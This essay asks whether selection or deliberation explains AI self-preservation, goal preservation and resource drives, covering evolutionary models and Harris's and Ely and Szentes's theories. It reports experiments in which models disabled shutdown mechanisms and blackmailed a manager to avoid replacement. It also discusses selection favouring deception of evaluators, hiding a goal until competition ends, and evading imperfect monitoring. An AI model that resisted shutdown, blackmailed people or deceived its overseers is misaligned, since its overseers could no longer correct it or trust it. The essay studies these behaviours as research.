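Selection has produced many creatures that don't protect themselves. Worker honeybees rarely lay eggs, and a worker that stings a mammal usually dies because her barbed sting stays in the skin. The queen, normally the workers' mother, goes on laying eggs that carry many of the same genes. Genes that make workers sting can therefore spread even though the workers that sting rarely leave offspring.

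Cells do the same inside the body. Animal cells can take themselves apart, and they do so when a virus infects them or the body no longer needs them. A human embryo's fingers start out joined by webbing, and they separate when the cells in the webbing self-destruct. Nearly all cells in a body have the same genes, but only eggs and sperm pass them on to children, so a skin cell that dies to stop an infection loses no descendants in the next generation. A cell that fails to die can start a cancer, whose cells multiply faster than their neighbours for a while but die with the body.

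Copies of an AI system are as closely related as the cells of one body. Suppose a long-running instance takes up as much memory as two fresh copies. If instances of one type shut themselves down to make room, and copies of the same type fill the space, a hundred instances become 3,200 after five rounds, while a hundred instances of a type that keeps running remain a hundred.

The advantage depends on who gets the freed memory. Suppose a share *s* of it goes to copies of the same type and the rest goes to all types in proportion to their numbers. If a share *x* of all instances end themselves, their type has 2*s* + 2(1 − *s*)*x* instances in the next round for each one now, and the type that stays has 1 + 2(1 − *s*)*x*. Ending oneself is therefore the better disposition when *s* is greater than 1/2, which is Hamilton's rule with a cost of one copy and a benefit of two. When *s* is less than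 1/2, instances that keep their memory spread. The most successful type would make room only for its own copies.

A deliberating agent could choose the same disposition if its goal isn't about itself. The bridge inspector should make way for two copies that will together inspect more bridges than it would. A chess robot whose goal is to win games *itself* should stay on, because its copies' wins don't advance that goal. Selection and deliberation lead to different dispositions here only for agents that care about themselves in particular.

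### How to tell the two apart

Deliberation predicts that an agent will stay on if this serves its goal, and selection predicts that it will stay on if this leaves more copies of its type. There are four possible cases:

| | Staying on leaves more copies | Stopping leaves more copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Staying on serves the goal** | Both predict that the agent stays on | Deliberation predicts staying on, selection predicts stopping |
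| **Stopping serves the goal** | Deliberation predicts stopping, selection predicts staying on | Both predict that the agent stops |

The bottom-left case is the most useful for an experimenter. A drive that an agent derives from its goal should disappear when it would defeat that goal, but a drive that comes from selection should persist. People have drives that persist in this way. For example, a father who has decided that saving his child from a fire is worth any risk still has to fight the urge to run away.

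The test works only if the agent believes that stopping serves its goal, because an agent that distrusts its replacement may resist for good reasons. The experimenter also has to know what the goal is. Selection can instil a desire to survive for its own sake, and an agent that reasons correctly from that desire will resist too.

A clear positive result would show that the agent didn't derive the drive from its intended goal, but not that selection had acted on the agent. Language models learn from text written by people, who are products of natural selection, so a model might learn to act like a creature that fears death without any selection among models.

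### Experiments with shutdown

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, where Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

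Shutdown would have stopped these models from finishing their task, so deliberation predicts that they would resist it. Selection might predict the same. To find out what caused the behaviour, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard, counting anything except going straight on to the shutdown as non-compliance.

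| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Share of 1,000 trials in which it complied |
|---|---|
| A warning in the middle of the task | 7% |
| Also told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Also told that this comes before everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

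OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the conditions in the last three rows, in 500 trials each.

The last row comes closest to the test. Once the task is over, staying on no longer helps to complete it, so a drive to stay on that didn't depend on the task should still have appeared. It appeared in none of the 1,000 trials, which makes a rate above roughly 0.3 per cent unlikely for that setting. The models' written reasoning also suggests they were trying to finish the task. In 33 per cent of the trials where Gemini had no advance instruction and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

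Critics replied in the discussion below the post that resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. They thought the clearer instructions had only outweighed that reasoning, not removed it. The reply was that protecting oneself for the sake of the task at hand differs from a habit of self-protection that a model carries into every situation. The critics thought this difference mattered little, because a capable system could work out afresh each time that staying on helps. Both sides explain the results by a goal the model is pursuing, without needing to assume a selected drive, so their dispute is about how dangerous deliberation is.

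A newer test had a similar outcome. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports in *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* that the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI tried the maths set-up on a DeepSeek model in October 2026. The model disabled the shutdown in 39 per cent of trials when it got only a warning, and in 2.56 per cent when it was clearly told to allow it.

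None of these experiments can fully separate the two explanations, because a model with a weak drive to survive and a strong habit of following instructions would also have complied after the task. A cleaner test would leave the model free to choose, give it a goal that its own shutdown would advance, and convince it of this.

### Experiments with replacement

Some experiments on replacing models meet more of these conditions. In a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, models worked as assistants in a fictional company and learned from emails that a manager planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. In one variant, the models had no assigned goal, and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. A model whose only goal was to serve the company should have accepted the replacement,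 but most models still blackmailed the manager.

Some of the models doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, so what looks like a drive that defeats the goal may be good deliberation. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, adds that harmful action was the only way for models to avoid replacement, so they may have treated the scenario as a problem to solve.

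Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model saw every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system, but switching when it played the new one. A model that considered only the company's interests would give the same answer in both roles.

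Thirteen of the 23 models contradicted themselves in this way in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. When playing the old system, models cited switching costs and risks that they dismissed when playing the new one. A control in which models judged two other systems showed that the distortion arose mostly when they played the old system.

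The bias persisted despite instructions that should have removed it. One model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, contradicted itself in 77 per cent of scenarios. The rate fell to 48 per cent when the model was told to put the company before its own interests, and to 32 per cent when it was told to accept replacement. In another version, the six models tested still showed the bias in 31 to 78 per cent of scenarios, although the old system was known to produce more malicious code.

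More reasoning reduced self-preservation. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 70 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting and 38 per cent at the highest. This counts against the idea that models arrive at self-preservation by reasoning about their goal, since more reasoning should then not reduce it. However, some models may have detected that they were being tested. The rate for a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33 to 20 per cent when the prompt described the task as an evaluation.

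I would not put much weight on these rates as evidence of a survival drive, and Migliarini and colleagues say that they measure choices, not motives. Within one experiment, the same model argued for either system depending on the role that a few lines of text had given it, so its arguments are weak evidence that it preferred one.

The models' responses to their successors are more suggestive. Calling the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the bias in both versions of Qwen3-30B, and mentioning a competitor raised it. When models went by their real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89 per cent of the time. It accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time, although Claude had the stronger benchmark results. Selection between types would produce this pattern if a later version counts as part of the same lineage. Deliberation would also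 produce it if a model expects its successors to share its goals, as would training on a company's description of its own products.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that in simulated worlds some models put their own survival first, while others prioritised their offspring or the group, and that survival behaviour could override the assigned task. The test requires this kind of conflict. But if a dead agent can't do its task, staying alive may serve the task rather than conflict with it.

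### Habits learned from human writing

Researchers disagree about the source of this behaviour. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes it to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that it is most likely a statistical pattern models pick up from training data full of human self-preservation.

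Anthropic has some evidence for the second view. According to The News International's *Anthropic paper reveals Sci-Fi's role in AI self-preservation behaviors*, the company linked behaviour such as blackmail to internet stories about AI systems that protect themselves. Conventional training lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but training on invented stories about AI systems that act ethically cut it by a factor of three or more. Stories would probably not make so much difference if models were deriving self-preservation from their goals.

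The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to other goals from simpler patterns of behavior that the scenarios trigger. I would go slightly further and say that pursuit of the task explains the shutdown experiments well, and that imitation explains much of the behavior in the replacement experiments. Neither set of results requires selection among AI systems.

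### Keeping the same goals

The deliberative argument for goal preservation is simpler. An agent is more likely to bring about what it wants now if it still wants it later (*Institutional AI*, 2026). This applies even when the agent has no reason to preserve itself. The bridge inspector, for example, should accept a replacement that inspects more bridges, but not one that would rather paint them. Gallow's agent with random desires also tends to keep them. The exceptions require somebody who reacts to the change, as when the responder takes a pill that gives her a temper because others will then treat her better.

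The argument is clearest for an agent with one definite goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that evolved agents have no single utility function, and argues that this lets them seize opportunities and avoid dangers that nobody could have predicted. An agent with many loosely ordered wants has no single goal to preserve, and it may not mind if the balance between them shifts.

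Selection requires that offspring resemble their parents, but only in traits that affect how many copies are made. Suppose that AI systems design their own successors, that their goals don't affect how many successors they have, and that each generation passes on its goals unchanged 98 per cent of the time. After a hundred generations, only about 13 per cent of lineages will have kept their goals throughout. Lineages that copy their goals more carefully gain no advantage, so goals drift. If goals affect the number of copies, selection favours the goals that increase it, whatever the original designer wanted.

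### Why fitness can fall

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris gives the most developed theory of such a process in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). He begins with a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If all offspring are exact copies of their parents, a population's average fitness never falls, and it rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by the average. For example, if half the members of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three each, average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. Average fitness in the next generation is 2.5, because three-quarters of its members belong to the fitter type.

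When copying is imperfect, selection may not maximize fitness. A less fertile type can outgrow a more fertile one if its altered descendants do nearly as well as it does, while those of the more fertile type do badly. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because on a graph of fitness the less fertile type sits on a low, broad plateau and the more fertile one on a tall, narrow peak.

Harris gives a formula for a smooth, bell-shaped peak. If the best type leaves *f* offspring and the creatures vary in *d* traits, the population around the peak multiplies each generation by

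*f* × (2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(*d*/2),

where ν is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the square of the peak's width. Suppose that there are two traits. On a narrow peak, the best type leaves 2 offspring and a typical mutation is half as large as the peak is wide, so ν is 0.25 and the population grows by a factor of 1.22. On a broad peak, the best type leaves only 1.5, but a typical mutation is a tenth of the width. Its population grows by a factor of 1.36 and takes over. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

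By the same reasoning, selection would favour AI systems whose successors still do well after their goals have shifted a little, whereas a deliberating agent would want to prevent the shift even if it didn't reduce the number of copies.

### A tree of programs

Harris thinks the biological model doesn't fit AI systems that design their successors. Mutations to DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, while an AI system might design a successor very different from itself. He therefore pictures all possible programs as an infinite tree. Each program has some probability of designing each program on the branches above it, and the process never returns to an earlier program.

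A program's designs depend only on the program, but people choose how much computing power to give its successors. This amount is the program's fitness, and it can depend on how well the program does its job or on what human judges think of it.

In this model, fitness can fall forever. If every program designs exactly one successor, selection has no alternatives to act on, so each program can be worse than the one before. A capable system could have reason to design a less capable one, since a step down can lead to something better later.

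Long-run success depends on a lineage's average growth factor per generation, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. If *Z*(*t*) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of a program has after *t* generations, the lineage exponent is the limit of the *t*-th root of *Z*(*t*) as *t* grows. Like the average over good and bad years in the previous section, this is a geometric average. In some trees growth keeps fluctuating so widely that the root never settles, and Harris then uses upper and lower limits.

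Suppose program P has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program R has a fitness of 1.5, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, P's lineage is twice as large as R's. After two they are equal, and after ten R's lineage has 768 units while P's still has 3. P's lineage exponent is 1 and R's is 2.

A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's and so grows at least as fast in the long run. When all the exponents exist, a branch whose exponent has dropped below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well for a long time first.

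Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and the steps halve in size each time. The first program has a fitness of 1 and a lineage exponent of 2. Its fitter successor has a fitness of 1.5 and the same exponent. That program's less fit successor has a fitness of 1.25, which is higher than the original's, but an exponent of only 1.5, so its line is bound to die out. Only the line that takes the fitter successor at every step keeps an exponent of 2.

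Suppose one system designs only successors that share its goal, while another designs whichever successors will get the most computing power. If the first system's best lineage grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation and the second's by 1.5, and the two start out equal, the second will be about 31 times as large after fifty generations. Goal preservation is no disadvantage if the best designs that share the goal grow as fast as any others.

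A deliberating designer that foresaw this could try to keep its goal and still compete by building successors that act exactly as the most successful rivals do until the competition is over, and only then pursue the goal. This works as long as carrying the idle goal uses no resources, because even a small use of resources would lower the lineage's exponent.

### Locked copies

Under a condition that Harris calls locking, every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces further locked copies. Harris proves that if locking holds and fitness is bounded, average fitness converges to the highest value that programs can reach or approach, and nearly all programs end up close to that value.

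To see why, suppose that the reachable maximum is 2 and that η is 0.1. At least a tenth of an unlocked program's offspring are locked, so its unlocked offspring multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. A locked program with a fitness of 1.9 multiplies by 1.9 every generation. Locked programs with high fitness therefore outgrow everything else. The same comparison works for any fitness level just below the maximum.

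A chance of making an ordinary copy isn't enough, because the copy's descendants can get worse. Harris considers a weaker condition, under which each program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees that the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the reachable maximum, but average fitness can rise and fall forever. Locking also fails if fitness has no upper limit, because new programs may be so successful that they outnumber all the earlier locked copies, while most of the new programs' successors are useless.

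Locked programs preserve their goals perfectly, and under Harris's conditions they take over. So goal preservation can survive selection, but which goals are preserved depends on fitness, and a locked goal can still become rare. In one of Harris's examples, programs on the main line have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1, and each also produces locked copies. Every locked type grows more slowly than those that locked later, so its share of the population tends to zero. A deliberating agent that locked its goal to protect it would preserve it in a dwindling share of systems.

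Programs in the theory don't communicate, form coalitions or change how they design successors in response to rivals or people, and they can't combine parts of several earlier systems. The theory therefore doesn't cover a designer that watches its competitors and adjusts its plans, as the one with the idle goal does.

### Selection for deceiving evaluators

Harris also applies the theorem to AI systems that can fool their evaluators. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving its evaluators, and that the two evolve independently, so deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under locking and bounded fitness, average fitness approaches its reachable maximum. If capability can contribute at most 1 and deception at most 0.5, that maximum is 1.5, and a population can approach it only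 if both parts approach their own maximums. Evolution therefore makes the systems as capable and as deceptive as they can be.

Selection favors deception whatever the first program's goals were. A designer that valued honesty would be less fit than an equally capable one that deceived its judges, and if it produced only honest successors, selection would remove its lineage. Deliberation, by contrast, would recommend deception only when it served the agent's goals.

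Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective measures, such as results on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. Systems might still find ways to score well without being useful, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human judges in particular. The result also depends on his assumption that deception and capability are independent. If deceiving people diverted resources from designing good successors, the most deceptive programs might not have the highest lineage exponents.

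## Whether resource acquisition, efficiency and consistency survive selection

Since fitness in Harris's model is computing power, resource acquisition looks like the easiest of Omohundro's drives to explain by selection. The argument that a rational agent would choose to acquire resources is less secure, because it depends on what the agent wants and what it would have to give up to get them.

### Why a rational agent might gather resources

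The best-known formal argument is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models an environment as a finite set of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose a robot must choose between going left, to a switch that turns it off for good, and going right, to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only the place where it ends up matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Being off gets the 4 in only six of them, so the robot goes right in the other eighteen. Going right is favoured more often for reasons that don't depend on these particular numbers. If an assignment makes being off the best end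 state, swapping that state's reward with the first room's makes staying in that room best. So at least as many assignments favour the first room as favour the switch, and still others favour the other two rooms.

Turner and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the end states reachable from one choice include a copy of those reachable from another. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling its rewards among states favour the choice with more end states as favour the other. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's score.

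They also define power as the average reward an agent can expect over many possible goals. If each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, a place where the robot can choose between two end states has a power of 2/3, and a place where it can choose among three has a power of 3/4. More power isn't always worth having, though. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, and one that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal for the rest, because the first action is a detour for most goals.

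The theorem is about keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to accumulating resources. They also assume a fully observable environment and an agent that chooses optimally, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption and extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some parameter can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes. Both results give all reshuffled goals equal weight, whereas designers try to pick a good one.

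### Valuing resources and pursuing them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for hoarded resources, since gathering them would delay the milk. Gallow rejects the reply that a superintelligent system could get resources with little downside. A downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so the reply already assumes something about the system's desires.

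Gallow's agent with random desires leans towards keeping its options open and, slightly, towards acts that leave less to chance. But Gallow finds no general lean towards resources, and the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

An agent that leans towards having more choices need not lean towards staying alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, up to three choices in all. It has four possible plans: take the safe option at the first, second or third opportunity, or never. Three of these begin with Russian roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan has a three in four chance of playing.

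Gallow and Turner and colleagues both find that random goals favour keeping options open, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The main difference is that Gallow's agents can also care about how they reach an outcome. A system that wants to calculate digits of π may dislike interrupting the calculation to gather resources, even if they would be very useful later. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else, much as most states live alongside their rivals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

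Neither analysis covers how real systems get their goals, which aren't random. How much a given system gains from more resources depends on whether its goal has an end. The chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible can always use more computing power. The milk system needs a way to get to the shop, and it can stop once the milk is on the table. It may keep a few extra resources in case something goes wrong, but each addition raises its chance of success by less than the last, and at some point the next one isn't worth the delay.

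Selection imposes no such stopping point. Suppose one type of program stops acquiring computing power once it has enough to run 100 copies. Another type starts with a single copy and uses whatever computing power it gets to make more copies, growing by 1 per cent per round. The second type overtakes the first after 463 rounds and keeps growing until something external limits it. This requires no desire for resources. A type that only stockpiled them would lose to the second type, because resources affect selection only when they are used to make copies.

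### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how such a type could spread through a competitive economy. Their model works as follows:

- A machine is a unit of hardware with an AI installed, and production uses it up in one round.
- Firms buy machines and electricity. The supply of electricity is fixed, and people decide how much each machine gets.
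- The AI splits the machine's output between new machines and consumption goods for people. An AI with setting *h* turns the first *h* units of output into machines and the rest into consumption goods.
- Every new machine carries an exact copy of the AI that made it.

Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets *e* units produces 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output.

| Machines | Electricity for each | Output of each | Total output | Output that replaces machines | Left for people |
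|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 1/2 | 1.33 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 1/3 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Each AI then has *h* = 1, so its machine makes one replacement and one unit of consumption goods, which pays for the electricity.

Now a copying error produces a machine with *h* = 1.5. If buyers can see exactly which AI a machine carries, they can refuse to pay anything for copies of this one. A firm that gave it one unit of electricity would have only half a unit of consumption goods to sell, which doesn't cover the cost of the electricity. The firm leaves it unplugged, and the type disappears. Transparency makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. If all machines traded at the same price, the firm would earn as much from the new type as from the old one, so it would have no reason to unplug it. Ely and Szentes therefore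 prove only that some equilibria with transparent AI are stable.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, they pay the same price for all of them, and firms give them all the same electricity. The new type leaves 1.5 copies per round, so one machine has about 58 descendants after ten rounds. Ely and Szentes show that the only stable equilibrium is then the one in the table's last row. Every machine turns all its output into machines and leaves nothing for people, but it has only enough electricity to make one machine, so no other type can do better.

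### Why a little opacity is enough

Ely and Szentes find that, surprisingly, good but imperfect monitoring doesn't give a result close to the transparent case. In their third version, buyers see an imprecise signal of how many copies a machine made, and the price of those copies can depend on the signal.

Suppose the error in the signal is never more than 0.1 in either direction, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. Normal machines make one copy, so their signals fall between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers treat every machine with a signal in this range as normal, which is reasonable while other types are very rare. They can detect a machine that makes slightly more than one copy only if its signal is above 1.1. Suppose, as the worst case for the new type, that people then destroy all its copies.

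| Extra copies per round | Chance of detection | Growth per round, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | × 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | × 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | × 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | × 1.00095 |

When a machine makes extra copies, its advantage is proportional to the deviation, but its risk of detection is proportional to the square of the deviation. A machine that makes 1 per cent more copies gains ten times the advantage of one that makes 0.1 per cent more, but is a hundred times as likely to be detected. Because the risk shrinks faster than the advantage, selection always favours a small enough deviation.

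The general argument uses the same comparison. Let *a* be the largest possible error, *G*(*x*) the probability that the error is at most *x*, and *g* the corresponding density. The type's growth is at least *h* *G*(1 + *a* − *h*), which equals 1 for normal machines. As *h* rises, this bound changes at the rate *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* *g*(1 + *a* − *h*). At *h* = 1, the first term is 1 because the error never exceeds *a*, and the second is 0 because the density falls to zero at *a*. A slight increase in *h* therefore raises growth by the full amount of the extra copies, however small *a* is.

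Better monitoring still slows the spread of deviant types, although the theorem does not cover speed. In the example, the most successful deviant type makes about 1 per cent more copies and doubles in about 140 rounds. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best deviant type's advantage would be about 0.01 per cent, and doubling would take about 14,000 rounds.

### Testing the assumptions

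The result depends on how the error is distributed. Suppose all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely. A machine that makes 1 per cent more copies then has a 5 per cent chance of detection, so its type shrinks if people destroy the machines they detect. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the error's density has no jumps.

It also depends on buyers accepting every machine that could be normal. In the original example, suppose people scrap all machines with a signal above 1.095, although a few of these are normal. The most successful type then makes about 1.005 copies, and people scrap about one machine in 200. That leaves exactly one replacement per machine, and every other type shrinks, so people keep nearly all their consumption goods. But no single firm has a reason to follow this rule. While self-promoting machines are rare, a machine with a signal of 1.097 is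 almost certainly a good one, and a firm that refused it would only leave it to a competitor. Firms would need a law or an agreement to hold them to the rule.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about the paper, suggests other changes. One is to assume that production gets more expensive as it expands. The fixed supply of electricity already has this effect, but it stops the growth only when nothing is left for people. Another is to let people offer the machines better contracts instead of just destroying the ones they catch. This would work with machines that deliberate, since a contract gives them a reason to act differently. But the machines in the model have a fixed setting and want nothing, so a contract wouldn't change what they do.

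Two further assumptions work in opposite directions. The first is that people control the electricity; machines that could secure their own would be harder to contain. The second is that each machine installs its own software on the machines it makes. If people instead installed a checked copy of the original AI on each new machine, a self-promoting type would make more hardware but no more copies of itself, so selection would have nothing to act on.

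### Efficiency and waste

Omohundro's chess robot improves its own design because the gain from a better algorithm exceeds the resources needed to develop it. Natural selection also favours traits whose benefits exceed the resources they use, but the benefits are measured in offspring. Suppose a larger brain uses 5 per cent of a forager's food and helps it find 8 per cent more. If offspring are proportional to the food left over, its lineage grows about 2.6 per cent faster per generation than others. If the brain helps it find only 3 per cent more, the lineage falls behind by about 2 per cent per generation, and its share halves roughly every 32 generations. Some cave-dwelling fish have lost the eyes that their surface relatives still have, and one likely reason is that eyes take energy to build and run.

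A deliberating agent wouldn't spend energy on useless eyes either. Selection and rational choice favour different things when an improvement helps a system achieve its goal without increasing its number of copies. Suppose an upgrade lets a bridge-inspection system find 10 per cent more cracks in a given time, although it inspects 5 per cent fewer bridges. A system whose goal is to find cracks should adopt it. But if customers pay per bridge and can't see which cracks an inspector missed, the upgraded version earns less and its owners run fewer copies, so selection favours the performance that customers can measure.

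A designer with foresight can accept a redesign whose first two versions work badly because the third will be much better, whereas selection tends to remove the first version before the third exists. A deliberating agent may also decide against improving itself. Gallow points out that an agent can't know in advance what it will choose once it is more intelligent, so enhancing its own mind may leave more to chance, which his agents with random desires tend to avoid.

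Natural selection and rational choice can both favour waste in contests. Suppose two systems compete for a contract worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one spends 25, the other's best response is also to spend 25, and in a large population this level of spending is evolutionarily stable. Together they spend half the contract's value, although each would have the same even chance of winning if both spent 1. Forest trees likewise grow tall trunks to compete for light, but would get about as much of it if they were all half as high.

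Two deliberating rivals could sign an enforceable agreement to spend 1 each, and each would then gain 49 on average instead of 25. Selection on inherited levels of spending has no step at which rivals make agreements, and it can even increase the waste. If the two systems compete for copies only with each other, as in the example of the two sellers, the stable level is 50 each, and their combined spending equals the whole value of the contract.

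Ely and Szentes's economy is wasteful in the same way. With 300 machines, it produces 50% more than with 100, but all of the output goes into replacing machines.

### The money pump

The usual argument for consistent choice is that inconsistent preferences let others take an agent's money. Suppose somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay $1 to swap what they have for something they prefer. If they start with A, they will swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again and $3 less.

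1. A trader offers C for A plus 1, and they accept.
2. The trader offers B for C plus 1, and they accept.
3. The trader offers A for B plus 1, and they accept.

They have A again and are 3 poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent whose preferences form a consistent ranking can't be exploited this way, because it would never pay to swap an option for one it ranks lower.

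The argument works only against someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the same person knows that the trader will make these three offers in this order and will leave if they refuse one. They can see that if they accept the second offer, they will also accept the third and end up with A, which they like less than C. So they accept only the first offer and keep C, having paid 1 for something they prefer to A.

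Even an agent that has a consistent ranking and looks ahead can suffer avoidable losses, though. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces someone who predicts its choices perfectly. Yesterday this person gave it 100 paperclips if they expected it to hand over 1 today, and nothing otherwise. The agent can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose it reasons evidentially and chooses what is best at each moment. If it learned the prediction, it would see no point in handing over the 1, so it would turn out to have received nothing. It therefore pays 90 to stay ignorant, hands over the 1 and ends up with 9. An agent that could adopt a plan and stick to it would refuse to pay the 90, hand over the 1 anyway and end up with 99.

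Omohundro pointed out that selection acts against a weakness such as a preference cycle only if something exploits it. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a preference cycle in a roundworm. At certain concentrations, the worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out that the cycle came from combining the choices of worms whose individual rankings were consistent but different. They trace such choices to the way smells interact within single sensory neurons. Nothing in the soil exploits the cycle by offering worms these three smells in turn, so it may never have done them much harm.

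Consistent choices seem to be more common than inconsistent ones. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that analyses of human and animal choices have found relatively few cycles. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) tested which females male flies preferred, using females from many inbred lines. The males' choices ranked the lines without cycles, and males had more offspring when they mated with females from the lines they preferred.

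### When an optimal forager goes in circles

Selection can also favour cyclic preferences directly. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) model an animal that maximises its long-term rate of energy gain, and find that it may do best by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. According to University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this result requires that what is available now indicates what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle.

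A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal finds two foods at a time but can eat only one, and the other may disappear while it eats. The last column shows what each food adds after subtracting the 1 unit of energy per minute that the animal would find elsewhere.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
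| B | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

- Between A and B, whichever the animal leaves will be gone when it has finished. It chooses A and gains 6 instead of 5.
- Between B and C, the same is true. It chooses B and gains 5 instead of 4.
- Between A and C, it can eat C in two minutes and still find A there. It chooses C first and gains 10 in total, whereas eating A first would gain only 6.

The animal also breaks the rule of rational choice that adding an option that isn't chosen shouldn't change the choice between the others. If it finds B and C, it chooses B. If A is there too, it chooses C, because it can then eat A as well. The university gives the example of a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. House B may be the better purchase when only A and B are for sale, but a third house can make A the best choice, because the houses take different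 amounts of time to renovate.

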